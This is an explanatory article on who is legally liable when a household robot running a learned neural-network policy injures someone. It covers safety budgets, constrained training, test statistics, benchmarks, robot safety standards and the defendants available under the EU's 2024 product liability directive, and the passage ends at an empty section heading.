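# Liability for harm caused by learned household robots

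## Learned household robots and the legal terms a claim uses

Liability law for household robots determines who pays when a robot working in a home injures someone or damages their property. That might be the company that built the robot, a company that supplied its software, a person steering it remotely, or the family that keeps it. Courts and legislatures developed most of the rules before these robots existed, for appliances, cars, medicines and careless neighbours. Lawyers now have to apply them to machines that run on a learned policy, a neural network that turns what the robot senses into movements and that developers train on examples or by trial and error.

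Such a network makes accidents hard to rule out and hard to explain. Its developer can measure how often harm happens but cannot promise that it never will, so the developer may set a safety budget, which is a limit on the rate or amount of harm it accepts, such as one injury per million operating hours. Some people will get hurt even when the robots stay within that limit. These injuries are called residual harm, and existing rules fit them worst because no part has broken and perhaps nobody was careless.

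### What is on sale in late 2026

The most familiar household robot is still the robot vacuum. The blog Live in the Future lists premium models at $500 to $1,500 and classifies them as fully autonomous. Most robot vacuums have no arms, which limits the damage they can do.

Machines with arms cost more and need more human help. Weave Robotics, an American start-up, is taking orders for Isaac 1, a wheeled robot with two claws for hands, at $7,999 or $449 a month. It picks up clothes, folds laundry and makes beds, and a human operator can take over for tricky tasks, as Popa reported in *Weave Robotics Isaac 1* (2026). Deliveries are due to start in California in autumn 2026 and in the rest of the United States through 2027, according to PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry*. An earlier Weave machine that only folds laundry, Isaac 0, was already shipping around San Francisco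 in February, according to Jungco (2026), in *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*.

NEO, from the robotics company 1X, has legs and five-fingered hands. It stands 5 feet 6 inches tall, weighs 66 pounds and can carry 55 pounds. The launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), listed a price of $20,000 for early buyers or $499 a month. Renters must commit to six months (Merritt, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, 2025).

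It is less clear whether any customer has a Neo yet. 1X promised its first US deliveries in 2026. Its factory in Hayward, California, is in full production, and the company plans to reach private customers by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called the robot "upcoming" on 3 November, which suggests that deliveries to customers had not begun by then.

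It is even harder to establish how much of its work a NEO does by itself. 1X has not specified which functions will run without human help at launch, as Notebookcheck pointed out, so any percentage would be a guess. The limited evidence suggests that humans will do a large share at first. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* spent a day with the robot around the time of its launch in October 2025. It put forks in a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and fetched water from the fridge, and a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset controlled all of it, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра. That test is a year old and the software has changed since, but 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that operators will do a considerable part of the work in the early period.

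Remote operators see through the robot's cameras and steer it from elsewhere. Owners book them through an app for chores the robot cannot yet do. According to 1X's order page, *NEO*, owners can also pilot the robot themselves from anywhere, so the operator during an accident could be the maker's employee or the owner. A claim would depend mostly on what the operator did if the accident happened during a remote session, but on the robot's design if it was acting alone.

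The Chinese company Unitree sells its R1 humanoid for $4,900 and delivers within weeks, and the American company Figure began testing its third-generation robot in real homes in late 2025, according to Ingold's *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (2026). Figure's robots are not yet dependable at housework. They completed 56% of chore trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). Few humanoids do housework so far. Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, as reported in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, and theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the recent growth.

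### How a learned policy differs from a programmed machine

A programmed machine follows instructions that an engineer wrote. A simple robot vacuum, for example, might have an instruction to reverse and turn when its bumper touches something. If the vacuum falls down the stairs, an investigator can read the program and look for a wrong or missing instruction.

A learned policy contains no written rules such as "keep hot water away from children". The robot described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* runs on a network that takes in images from cameras in the head and palms, signals from touch sensors in the fingertips and the position of the robot's own body, and outputs commands for every joint from the legs to the fingers. Training adjusted the very large set of numbers inside the network until the robot moved well, and none of those numbers stands for a rule. Many developers put written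 limits around the network as a separate safeguard, but an investigator who wants to know why the arm went left instead of right can inspect every number and still have no answer.

The lack of rules is also the selling point, because the robot can attempt acts that nobody planned for. In NEO, for example, one model takes a spoken or typed request and generates a picture of how the action would unfold, and another model converts that picture into movements. 1X trained the system on internet video and then fine-tuned it on data from robots, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. In its press release, 1X (2026) listed ironing a shirt and brushing a person's hair among the tasks the robot performed with no example of them in its training data. A traditional safety engineer would have wanted objects such as a hot iron and a human head listed beforehand.

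A robot's behaviour also varies from one occasion to the next. The same request can produce a different path across the kitchen because somebody has moved a chair or the sun is lower. Many policies use random numbers to generate movements, so the robot can move differently even in an identical scene. Engineers may therefore rerun an accident scene twenty times in a laboratory without reproducing the accident. That failure is weak evidence that the robot behaved properly on the day.

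1X advertises that NEO gains abilities with every software update, and Weave updates its laundry folder weekly. Because one set of numbers controls everything the robot does, retraining that improves towel folding can also change how it carries a saucepan, and the change reaches every robot that installs the update. Ingold notes that the frameworks of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the main US federal agency for such goods, were designed for products that stay substantially the same after they leave the factory.

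### Three ways a robot can fail with every part working

Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, argue in an October position paper, *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, that a household robot should keep to its safety requirements in situations its developers never anticipated, including when it cannot finish the job. They describe three ways that protection fails, which can lead to accidents. Their household examples are thought experiments, tied to laboratory results where possible, and they do not estimate how often each type of failure occurs.

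A robot can cause harm because its safety constraint is wrong. For example, somebody might ask a robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has looped around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot's safety check covers the distance between its arm and the pitcher, and the arm stays well clear, but the cord tightens and drags the pitcher to the floor. The robot stayed within its constraint throughout, but the constraint didn't account for the cord. Similar failures occurred in 30 trials of a system that infers from camera images where a real four-legged robot may safely go. The remaining failures came from misreading the situation or putting the boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

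A robot following a correct rule can still cause harm if it relies on outdated evidence. Suppose it wipes up washable paint with a dark cloth, and another request interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. Later somebody asks it to wipe a pale chair. The folded cloth shows no paint, and the task record reads "cleaned", although the robot had only started rinsing. Tsai and colleagues want the restriction on the cloth to stay in force until a fresh check of that same cloth justifies lifting it. A stained chair is a small loss, but the same mistake would be more serious if the cloth had wiped up drain cleaner.

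The last route is a fallback that comes too late or does not work. Suppose a robot carrying a container stops hard when a person steps into its path. This is safe if the container is empty, but if it is full, the stop throws the contents at the person. A gentler stop would protect the person from both the collision and the spill, but it takes longer, so it has to begin earlier. Tsai and colleagues cite a test with a robot arm carrying water. When the controller ignored the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller allowed for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. The arm was bolted in place, so the figures do not carry over to a walking humanoid, which also has to keep its balance.

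The routes can combine in one accident, and in each route every component may have worked as its designers intended. This is a problem for an injured person, who then has no broken part, such as a snapped cable or burnt-out chip, to show a judge.

### The terms of a claim

The injured person who brings a claim is the claimant, and the person or company the claim is against is the defendant. What the claimant has to show depends on the kind of liability.

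Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show what a reasonably careful person or company would have done, and that the defendant did less. A driver who runs over a cyclist while texting is negligent. But a maker that took all reasonable care is not liable in negligence, however badly its robot hurt someone.

Strict liability does not require proof that the defendant was careless. The traditional example is the keeper of a tiger, who is liable for a mauling even if the keeper took great care in caging it.

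Product liability is the law on harm that products cause. In the United States, a claimant can often sue a manufacturer in both negligence and strict liability. In the European Union, the main instrument is Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the "2024 Directive"). It imposes strict liability for defective products, including software, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

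A product is defective if it lacks the safety the law requires. The defect may be in a single unit, such as a robot that left the factory with a loose bolt in its wrist, or in the design, which every unit shares. Poor warnings can also make a product defective. Claims about a learned policy will usually allege a design defect, because every robot on the same software version runs the same network.

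Causation is the link between the injury and the defendant's carelessness or the product's defect. Courts usually start by asking whether the injury would have happened anyway. If a child trips over a rug beside the robot with the loose wrist bolt, the maker does not pay, because the child would have tripped even if the bolt had been tight.

Under strict product liability, the claimant need not show that the maker was careless but must still show that the product was less safe than the law requires. Without the second requirement, a company that sells kitchen knives would owe money for every finger its knives cut, and manufacturers would in effect be insuring their customers against accidents. The keeper of a tiger faces a harsher rule, under which the claimant has no defect to prove. In design cases, strict liability is closer to negligence than the names suggest, because judging a design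 usually involves comparing it with what the maker could have built instead, which comes close to asking whether the maker chose carefully.

The main obstacle to a claim for residual harm is the requirement of a defect. If a fleet injures people at the rate its maker planned for, and that rate counts as safe enough, then the robots are not defective and the injured person gets nothing from the maker, in strict liability or otherwise. Ingold thinks the problem is more basic, since product-liability doctrine assumes clear human oversight and products that behave predictably. This seems a little too strong, because courts have long dealt with medicines whose makers know roughly how many patients will suffer a side effect but not which ones. The harder question with robots is likely to be what a safe enough design would have been.

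### The kettle case

An invented accident illustrates the terms. A six-year-old is visiting a home that has a leased humanoid robot. The robot is carrying a kettle of hot water when it turns towards the child, and the water scalds the child. The loss is $60,000. The maker had created the robot's learned policy by fine-tuning another company's model, and had sent the robot a software update 11 days before the accident. The owner, in the everyday sense of the person who leases the robot and keeps it at home, had told it to hurry.

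These facts fit all three of the Berkeley group's routes, and each could have caused the same scald. The robot's motion limits may have been the same for a full kettle as for an empty one. Its record of the room may have been made before the child walked in. Or its sensors may have detected the child too late for a gentle stop, and a hard stop threw the water. The child's lawyer will want to know what the update changed, and the maker's lawyer will emphasize the instruction to hurry.

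The maker has 50,000 of these robots in homes, more than all the humanoids that Counterpoint counted worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, so the case is set somewhat in the future. Each robot works 1,000 hours a year, so the fleet works 50 million. The fleet causes one injury per million hours, which is the rate the safety budget allows. Each household therefore has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of an injury each year, and the fleet injures about 50 people a year.

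The maker could have used a different policy, one that slows the robot down near people. That would cut the rate to 0.4 injuries per million hours. In one version of the case the slower policy costs $25 per robot per year, and in another it costs $40. If every injury costs as much as the child's, the yearly totals are these:

| | Current policy | Policy that slows near people |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries per million hours | 1 | 0.4 |
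| Injuries in the fleet | 50 | 20 |
| Loss at $60,000 per injury | $3.0 million | $1.2 million |
| Extra cost at $25 per robot | none | $1.25 million |
| Extra cost at $40 per robot | none | $2.0 million |

Slowing down would prevent harm to 30 people and $1.8 million in losses a year, or $36 per robot. The slower policy would prevent more loss than it costs at $25 per robot, but not at $40.

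## What a statistical safety budget promises and how it is tested

A safety budget of one injury per million operating hours, like the kettle maker's, limits the average injury rate across the whole fleet but does not guarantee that rate for any one household's robot. Developers can train the policy to stay under such a limit and test the finished robot against it. Both steps measure injuries less directly than the wording of the budget suggests.

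### Training a policy to stay under a limit

In reinforcement learning, a network improves by trial and error, usually in simulation, while a program scores each attempt. To include safety, researchers keep two scores, a reward for getting the chore done and a cost for anything unsafe. They then look for the policy that solves this problem:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(t) ] while keeping E[ Σ γᵗ c(t) ] ≤ d

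The letter t numbers the steps of a run, which is one attempt at a chore. At each step the program gives a reward r(t), perhaps 1 point for finishing the chore, and a cost c(t), perhaps 1 point for a collision. Σ adds up the points over the run. E is the expected value, the average over all the runs the policy might produce, and d is the highest average total cost the developer accepts. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less. With γ at 0.99, a collision 500 steps into a run counts for less than 1% of a collision at the start, so anyone comparing two budgets should check whether both developers discounted.

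An untrained policy is usually far over the limit, and training changes it only a little at a time. The program therefore trains it on the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is a penalty weight, and adjusts the weight after each round:

new λ = old λ + α × (measured average cost − d)

The step size α sets how fast the weight moves. Suppose the limit d is 2.5 points, α is 0.1 and the robot's collisions average 12.5 points a run. The weight goes up by 1, so collisions count for more in the next round. If the average is still over the limit, the weight goes up again. Once the average drops to 2.0, the weight falls by 0.05 and the reward counts for slightly more in training. The weight never goes below zero.

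*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a simulated household robot. Its policy was a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The robot had to find objects in computer-generated houses, pick them up, or do both. It received 1 cost point for disturbing an object unrelated to the task, 2 for disturbing several at once, and 1 for hitting something that could damage its hardware.

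The researchers set the limit as a share of the cost that an earlier method, FLaRe, had run up when it trained for task success alone. On the task of finding an object they tried three limits:

| Limit, as a share of FLaRe's cost | Limit in points per run | Average cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (FLaRe) | none | 12.36 | 82.2% |
| 50% | 6.18 | 5.91 | 86.8% |
| 20% | 2.47 | 1.85 | 86.5% |
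| 10% | 1.24 | 1.16 | 82.2% |

Tightening the limit from 50% to 20% removed more than two-thirds of the remaining cost and hardly affected success. Tightening it to 10% lowered success by about four points. Two of the three policies finished only about 5% under their limits, as expected, because the method eases the pressure to be safer once the average cost is low enough. Someone has to choose the limit d, and a written record of that choice can become evidence against the developer, as a later section discusses.

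Across all three tasks, with the limit at 20%, Zhang and colleagues report 83.58% less cost than the best earlier method and a success rate 3.85% higher. *SafeDojo* (2026) tries to improve on this by keeping the constrained formula but training on costs that a video model predicts, so that the policy can learn from predicted accidents. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) object to relying on an average. Their method adds a second network that estimates whether the robot can still stay safe, based on the worst moment ahead rather than the running total. Training optimizes only for the chore while the robot can stay safe, and only for getting back to safety when it can't.

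Across five simulated benchmarks, ShieldVLA's average safety-violation score was 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher. Tayal and Nambi count a run as a success only if the robot reaches the goal without a violation. By that measure, ShieldVLA succeeded in 32% to 68% of runs, depending on the benchmark. Tayal and Nambi have not yet tested it on a physical robot.

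### What an average limit leaves open

Zhang and colleagues started with a stricter goal of no penalty points in any run. They judged that reinforcement learning could not solve that problem directly, so they limited the average instead. This is a big concession, because a policy that averages 1.85 points a run could disturb something in every run and still be within its limit of 2.47.

An average also doesn't show how severe the worst injuries are. One injury costing $3 million, such as permanent brain damage to a child, would produce the same yearly loss as the kettle fleet's 50 injuries at $60,000 each. If the maker's budget counts injuries instead of dollars, the year with one injury would look 50 times better.

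The risk can also differ between homes. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 homes have small children, and the robots there injure people at five times the budgeted rate. Those homes would account for 5 million hours and 25 injuries a year. If the other 45,000 homes had another 25 injuries, the fleet would still average exactly one per million hours. A home with small children would then have a 1 in 200 chance of an injury each year, against 1 in 1,800 elsewhere. Families with children could not learn this from the published figure.

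An event that happens once in a million hours will almost certainly never occur during training, so developers base the cost on more frequent events that they hope go along with injury. SafeVLA's cost counted disturbed objects and knocks to the robot but included nothing about people. ShieldVLA had a vision-language model answer questions about each camera frame, such as how close the nearest obstacle was, and the researchers chose by hand how much each answer counted.

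The choice of stand-in matters a lot. When Tayal and Nambi replaced those ratings with a signal for collision or no collision, a simulated wheeled robot's average cost fell from 6.90 to 2.80, but its success rate fell from 54% to 31%. Neither signal would have helped much in the kettle case. Hot water can reach a child without the robot colliding with anything, and a collision signal would record that run as safe.

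A developer could instead limit the probability that a run contains any violation, for example to one in a million. This rules out a policy that does a little harm in every run. If the cost counts violations, keeping the average cost at or below d also keeps the chance of any violation at or below d. That bound is useful when d is one in a million but tells us nothing when d is 2.47, because a probability never exceeds 1. A probability limit still does not account for severity, and it allows many violations across a large fleet. If each robot in the kettle fleet did five chores an hour, the fleet would do 250 million a year, and a one-in-a-million limit would allow 250 chores with a violation that year.

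A hard limit, by contrast, is set in a conventional program that sits between the network and the motors and overrides any command above a set speed or force, whatever the network has learned. *VLSA* (2025) argues for enforcing such limits while the robot is running, because training treats safety as a soft objective and leaves behaviour dependent on a network's probabilistic output. The argument seems right, though incomplete. A cap on arm speed holds in every home and after every update, and an investigator can read it.

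But a hard limit restricts only the quantity it applies to. A robot that stays within limits on speed and force can still pour hot water on someone. A rule that forbids tilting a full kettle near a person would cover that case, but the robot would have to recognise that the kettle is full and that a person is near. Both judgements will probably come from a learned network, so the guarantee would be only as reliable as that network.

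### Fifty injuries a year and three million test hours

The kettle fleet's 50 injuries in 50 million hours a year are an average. If injuries happen independently, chance alone would put the total between roughly 36 and 64 in about 95% of years. A year with 60 injuries therefore doesn't show that the maker exceeded its budget, and even 40 injuries aren't quite enough to show that it kept to it. The section on the European directive discusses whether injuries within the budget can still count as the result of a defect.

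Showing the injury rate is harder before anyone has bought a robot. If injuries occur at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. The developer wants a test long enough that a robot with an injury rate exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of completing it without an injury. Setting e^(−rT) equal to 0.05 gives rT ≈ 3, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a limit of one injury per million hours, T is about 3 million hours. A thousand robots working 8 hours a day would need about 375 days without an injury to pass.

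A developer who sees one injury during the test needs about 4.7 million hours, or 593 days, to support the same claim. A robot that only just meets the budget will nearly always fail the injury-free version of the test. Even the slower policy in the kettle case, at 0.4 injuries per million hours, has only a 30% chance of completing 3 million hours without an injury. To be reasonably confident of passing, a developer needs a robot several times safer than the budget requires.

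The same calculation shows how little we can learn about rare events from a small test. Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA eliminated runs with a cost above 10 points, and that its worst runs had 1/35 the cost of FLaRe's. Their test sets had 171 to 200 scenes per task. Even zero bad runs in 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%. At that rate, a robot doing several chores a day would have a bad run every few weeks.

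Once the kettle fleet is in customers' homes, it logs 3 million hours in 22 days. This is by far the quickest way to collect the evidence, but the families living there bear the risk during that time.

This arithmetic assumes that the robot will face conditions in use similar to those in testing, but it may not. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Physical AI* that a skill learned under one set of conditions may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes. Agia (2026) adds in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that small errors compound as a robot continues from a position it should not have been in.

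In SafeVLA's tests, the policy met its limit of 2.47 points when finding an object in the ordinary test houses. Changing the colours, lighting or materials raised the average cost to between 2.5 and 3.2 points, over the limit in every case. When the task was picking up an object, most of the changes lowered the cost, so a developer can't tell without testing whether a new setting will raise or lower it. These changes affected only how the houses looked. A visit from a six-year-old differs more from a test with adult volunteers in tidy flats, so such tests are weaker evidence of how safely the robot will behave around the child.

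A software update raises a similar doubt, because the test hours were accumulated on the old version of the network. Gao and colleagues treat validation of new weights, the numbers inside the network, as a required step before release. On a strict view, the count of test hours goes back to zero with each update. Weave updates its laundry folder weekly. If a company did the same with a thousand test robots, each version would get 56,000 test hours, and a week without injuries would show only that the injury rate was below about 54 per million hours.

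In the kettle case the update was 11 days old. Even if every robot had installed it on the first day, the fleet would have worked about 1.5 million hours on the new version, half of what the test needs. The maker could argue that the update changed the network very little, so the older hours should still count. That may be true, but it would need separate tests to support it, and the argument gets weaker the more the update changed how the robot moves.

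### How often a successful chore includes a violation

Injuries are too rare to study directly, so researchers count violations of safety rules in simulation, where thousands of runs are practical. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 measured whether the robot did anything unsafe while completing its chore, which ordinary success rates don't show.

*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 97 simulated tasks, each with a hazard. A robot can finish every task safely, but the obvious way of doing it is unsafe. In one task, the robot is told to move a coffee can that has a bottle standing on it onto a plate. If it just grabs the can, it completes the instruction but knocks the bottle down. Some hazards are present at the start, like the bottle, while others arise as the arm moves or after it lets go. The simulation runs for five more seconds after the robot finishes, in case something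 slides or tips over.

Four existing policies attempted each task 30 times. They completed 33.7% of the runs, but 70.8% of the completed runs included a violation, so only 9.8% of all runs were both complete and safe. The policies did worst when the hazard was present from the start, with violations in 91.8% of those runs. To check the automatic scoring, human reviewers watched 240 videos and agreed with about 96% of the violations the software had flagged.

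Luo and colleagues also tried telling the robots to be careful. A general request to work safely left the share of unsafe successes almost unchanged, at 70.0%. When the instruction named the particular hazard, the policies did worse, completing only 22.0% of runs, and 73.2% of those completed runs were unsafe. In the kettle case, the owner told the robot to hurry. Since these policies responded poorly to safety instructions, an owner who had said "be careful" might not have prevented the scald. Luo and colleagues did not test instructions to hurry.

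Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCasa*, found a much lower figure. They ran one policy, an earlier version of one that SafeStage tested, 600 times on six simulated kitchen chores, such as moving an object from the counter to a cabinet. Two people watched the videos and marked drops and collisions. The researchers then set aside 80 runs that were ambiguous or hard to classify, which left 520:

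| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chore completed | 358 | 41 | 399 |
| Chore failed | 79 | 42 | 121 |
| Total | 437 | 83 | 520 |

About 10% of the completed chores and 35% of the failed ones were unsafe. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because in some of the 80 discarded runs the robot did more than one unsafe thing. The rest of the SafeCasa dataset can't be used to estimate how often accidents happen, because the researchers caused many of its accidents on purpose, by making the gripper open early or putting an obstacle in the way.

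The gap between 71% and 10% comes largely from the design of the tests. Luo and colleagues set a trap in every scene, while Kim and colleagues let a policy do ordinary chores and watched what went wrong. The lower figure is probably more realistic for a household, though it comes from a single policy and six chores. The higher figure is more informative about what happens when a kitchen contains a trap, and real kitchens contain some.

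These tests count simulated violations, such as a toppled bottle or a pear dropped onto the counter from too high up, in which nobody gets hurt. To estimate injuries from them, a developer would need to know how many violations occur for each injury. Suppose the kettle fleet did one chore per hour like those in SafeCasa, with violations in 16% of them. It would commit 8 million violations a year, and 50 injuries would mean one for every 160,000 violations. Neither benchmark provides evidence on whether the real ratio is close to that, and it must depend heavily on whether the robot is holding a pear or a kettle.

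A maker could try to measure the ratio in its own fleet by using software to detect drops and collisions, but such software is not yet reliable. Kim and colleagues trained vision-language models to spot unsafe runs, and the most accurate was right about 75% of the time on runs from a real policy, compared with 67% for labelling every run safe.

### Failure rates and the state of the robot standards

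Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with the parts of a machine meant to prevent harm, such as an emergency stop or a speed limiter. Its standards set numerical limits on how often these parts may fail dangerously. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function in frequent or continuous use, SIL 2 means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and SIL 3 means fewer than one per 10 million. ISO 13849-1, which covers machinery control systems, uses performance levels d and e for the same two bands.

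SIL 2 looks much like the kettle maker's budget, but it counts dangerous failures, meaning those that would stop a safety function from working if somebody needed it. A speed limiter that no longer limits speed is one example. Most such failures hurt nobody because no one is in the way at the time. A robot can also injure people while every safety function works, for example when an emergency stop throws hot water.

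Engineers calculate these rates from component failure data, allowing for duplicated parts and for self-tests that catch faults early. The method works for relays, sensors and processors, but it is of little use for a learned policy, whose mistakes come from what it learned rather than from parts wearing out. A maker can therefore give a credible failure rate for a robot's speed limiter but has no comparable figure for the network that decides where to put a kettle.

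The international standard closest to household robots is ISO 13482, on service robots, whose current edition dates from 2014. Its draft replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers both personal and commercial robots, accounts for physical contact between robots and people, and adds material on functional safety. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025, and it was still awaiting approval in June 2026.

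Legged robots need further safeguards because they have to keep moving to stay upright. Cutting the power is safe for a robot arm bolted to a bench, but a humanoid may fall over, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button. The standard being prepared for such machines is ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. In June 2026 it was at the committee-draft stage, well before a final draft. It won't apply to homes, because it is limited to industrial environments, and the description of the matching European project published by DIN, the German standards body, lists household robots as non-industrial. The European project also excludes hazards from dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids, so even a factory version of the kettle accident might fall outside it.

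ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robot arms, has moved faster. Its latest revision, the first since 2011, adds explicit functional-safety requirements, according to OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards*. ISO is also drafting *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a standard for the requirements that industrial and service robots have in common. It was a working draft in April 2026, and according to its scope, people of any age or ability may use service robots.

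## Working out who can be held responsible

A claim for compensation needs a named defendant, and a safety budget, which describes a whole fleet, doesn't identify one. Ian Stewart, a Los Angeles litigator writing in CLM, a publication for people who handle insurance claims, lists four candidates: the company that built the hardware, the developer of the underlying AI model, the firm that put the system together, and an owner who gave an ambiguous command. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (the 2024 Directive) also extends liability to importers, warehouses, shops and online marketplaces.

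Robots that reach the EU market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 directive, which left it uncertain whether software is a product. Member states have to write the new rules into national law by that date, and Austria looks likely to miss the deadline. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, noted five days before it that the Austrian government had not yet sent parliament a bill.

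### The robot maker

A claimant would normally start with the company whose name is on the robot. Under Article 8 of the 2024 Directive, a manufacturer is liable for damage caused by its defective product, even if the company was not careless. Article 4's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that has someone else build the product, or that sells it under its own brand. A supermarket chain that put its logo on a Chinese humanoid would therefore be a manufacturer. The rules also apply to leased robots, because they cover any commercial supply of a product for use.

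The maker is also liable for defective components that it built in or allowed others to build in. Article 4 counts software and connected digital services as components. Stewart expects that finding the faulty part of a humanoid, and so the company responsible for it, may take forensic engineering that did not exist five years ago. But in a European claim against the maker, it's enough to show that the robot as a whole was defective. The companies can dispute among themselves whether the camera or the network caused the defect.

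*Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper, asks whether a robot's original manufacturer is no longer at fault once a new model runs on the old hardware. Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the answer depends on control. The maker is still liable if it supplied the new model or consented to it. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the Directive, a maker does not consent merely by making an installation technically possible or by recommending a brand. Suppose an owner downloads a defective laundry skill from an unrelated company. If the robot maker presented the skill as part of its product, both companies are liable. If the maker merely allowed such downloads, the skill's developer may be the only defendant. The maker's continuing ability to send updates complicates the maker's defence, because Article 4 treats that ability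 as a form of control.

### The developer of the underlying model

The kettle robot's maker fine-tuned another company's model. The model's supplier could be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. The recitals treat a provider of AI systems as a manufacturer whether its software runs on the robot or in the cloud. The claimant has to show that the model was defective and that it made the robot defective.

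The second company can reasonably reply that fine-tuning changed the numbers inside its network, and that the model may never have moved a kettle until the robot maker trained it to. Article 11 also releases a component maker from liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. The claim against the second company would be stronger if the flaw was already in the model before fine-tuning, for example if the model often failed to notice small children, and robots from several makers had the same weakness.

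American law is similar. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that many courts follow, a component supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product and the combination was defective. A model developer whose engineers helped with the fine-tuning would therefore be more exposed to liability than one that only delivered the model file.

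#### When the model was free

The 2024 Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, such as a robot model that a university group publishes on an open repository. If a company then builds that model into a robot it sells, the company is liable for the model's defects and the university group is not. The company also cannot use the Directive to recover the compensation from anyone else.

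The exclusion does not cover all software that is given away. The recitals describe open-source licences as ones that let anyone run, copy, study, change and redistribute the software, so a model whose licence forbids certain uses may not qualify. Software supplied in return for personal data usually does not qualify either, because that counts as commercial supply. It is less clear how courts would treat a chip company that gives away a robot model to sell more chips.

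### Importers, warehouses, shops and marketplaces

A family in Portugal may struggle to enforce a judgment against a company in Shenzhen or California. When the manufacturer is outside the Union, the 2024 Directive therefore makes the importer liable as well. It also makes any authorised representative liable, meaning a company in the Union that has the manufacturer's written mandate to act for it. The claimant still has to prove the defect but needs no evidence about how the importer behaved.

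If the manufacturer has no importer or representative in the Union, the injured person can claim against the fulfilment service provider, a business that does at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching without owning the goods. This could help a family that orders a robot from the website of a maker outside the Union and receives it from a Dutch warehouse. Postal and parcel carriers are exempt.

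An ordinary shop is liable only if the claimant cannot identify a defendant in the Union, asks the shop to name one or to name its own supplier, and gets no answer within a month. But a shop that itself brings robots in from outside the Union is an importer and can't avoid liability by replying. The Slovenian reseller behind Legit's *Disclaimer and Safety Instructions* for Unitree humanoids would be an importer if it buys directly from China.

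The one-month rule also applies to an online marketplace, but only if the listing would lead an average consumer to think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was supplying the robot. A marketplace that stores and ships the robot may also be liable as a fulfilment service provider.

In most American states, strict liability extends to every commercial seller in the chain of distribution, although many states protect a shop that sold the product in its sealed packaging if the claimant can sue the maker. Courts disagree about online marketplaces. A California appeal court held in *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020) that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that another company sold on its site. The Texas Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), a case about a toddler who swallowed a battery from a remote control.

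### The company behind the remote operator

If a person was steering the robot when it caused harm, that person's employer is a possible defendant. According to PYMNTS, the operators who step in for Weave's Isaac 1 are Weave employees.

In most legal systems, an employer is liable for harm that an employee carelessly causes in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The claimant has to show that the robot's operator was an employee at work and caused the injury by failing to take reasonable care. Under German law, an employer can avoid this liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. If the operator works for a contractor, the claimant may have to sue the contractor or show that the robot company was careless, for example by giving one operator too many robots to watch.

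Proving that an operator was careless will often depend on what happened within a few seconds. When Weave's laundry folder gets stuck, a specialist takes over for 5 to 10 seconds and then hands back control, according to Jungco. An injury just after the handover could result from an error by either the specialist or the network. An operator can also be careless without steering. 1X describes NEO's Scheduled Expert Mode as having an expert "remotely supervise" the robot, and a supervisor who watches the robot swing a kettle towards a child and doesn't stop it has arguably been careless.

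The 2024 Directive offers a second route to liability. Article 4 defines a related service as a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions, and counts it as a component. If NEO cannot do a chore without a remote expert, the remote service seems to fit this definition. The robot maker would then be liable for defects in a service it supplied or approved, and a separate company running the service could be liable too.

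It is uncertain whether a "related service" under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers a remote operator's mistake. The recitals give automated examples, such as live traffic data and voice assistants, and exclude services as such. The software that carries the video and commands probably counts. One operator's clumsy movement looks more like ordinary negligence than a defect, though a service that regularly gives operators delayed video could well be defective. Internet access is not a related service, so the broadband company is not liable on that basis. A robot that becomes dangerous when the connection drops, for example while it is holding hot water, can still be defective.

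### Collecting the money and dividing the bill

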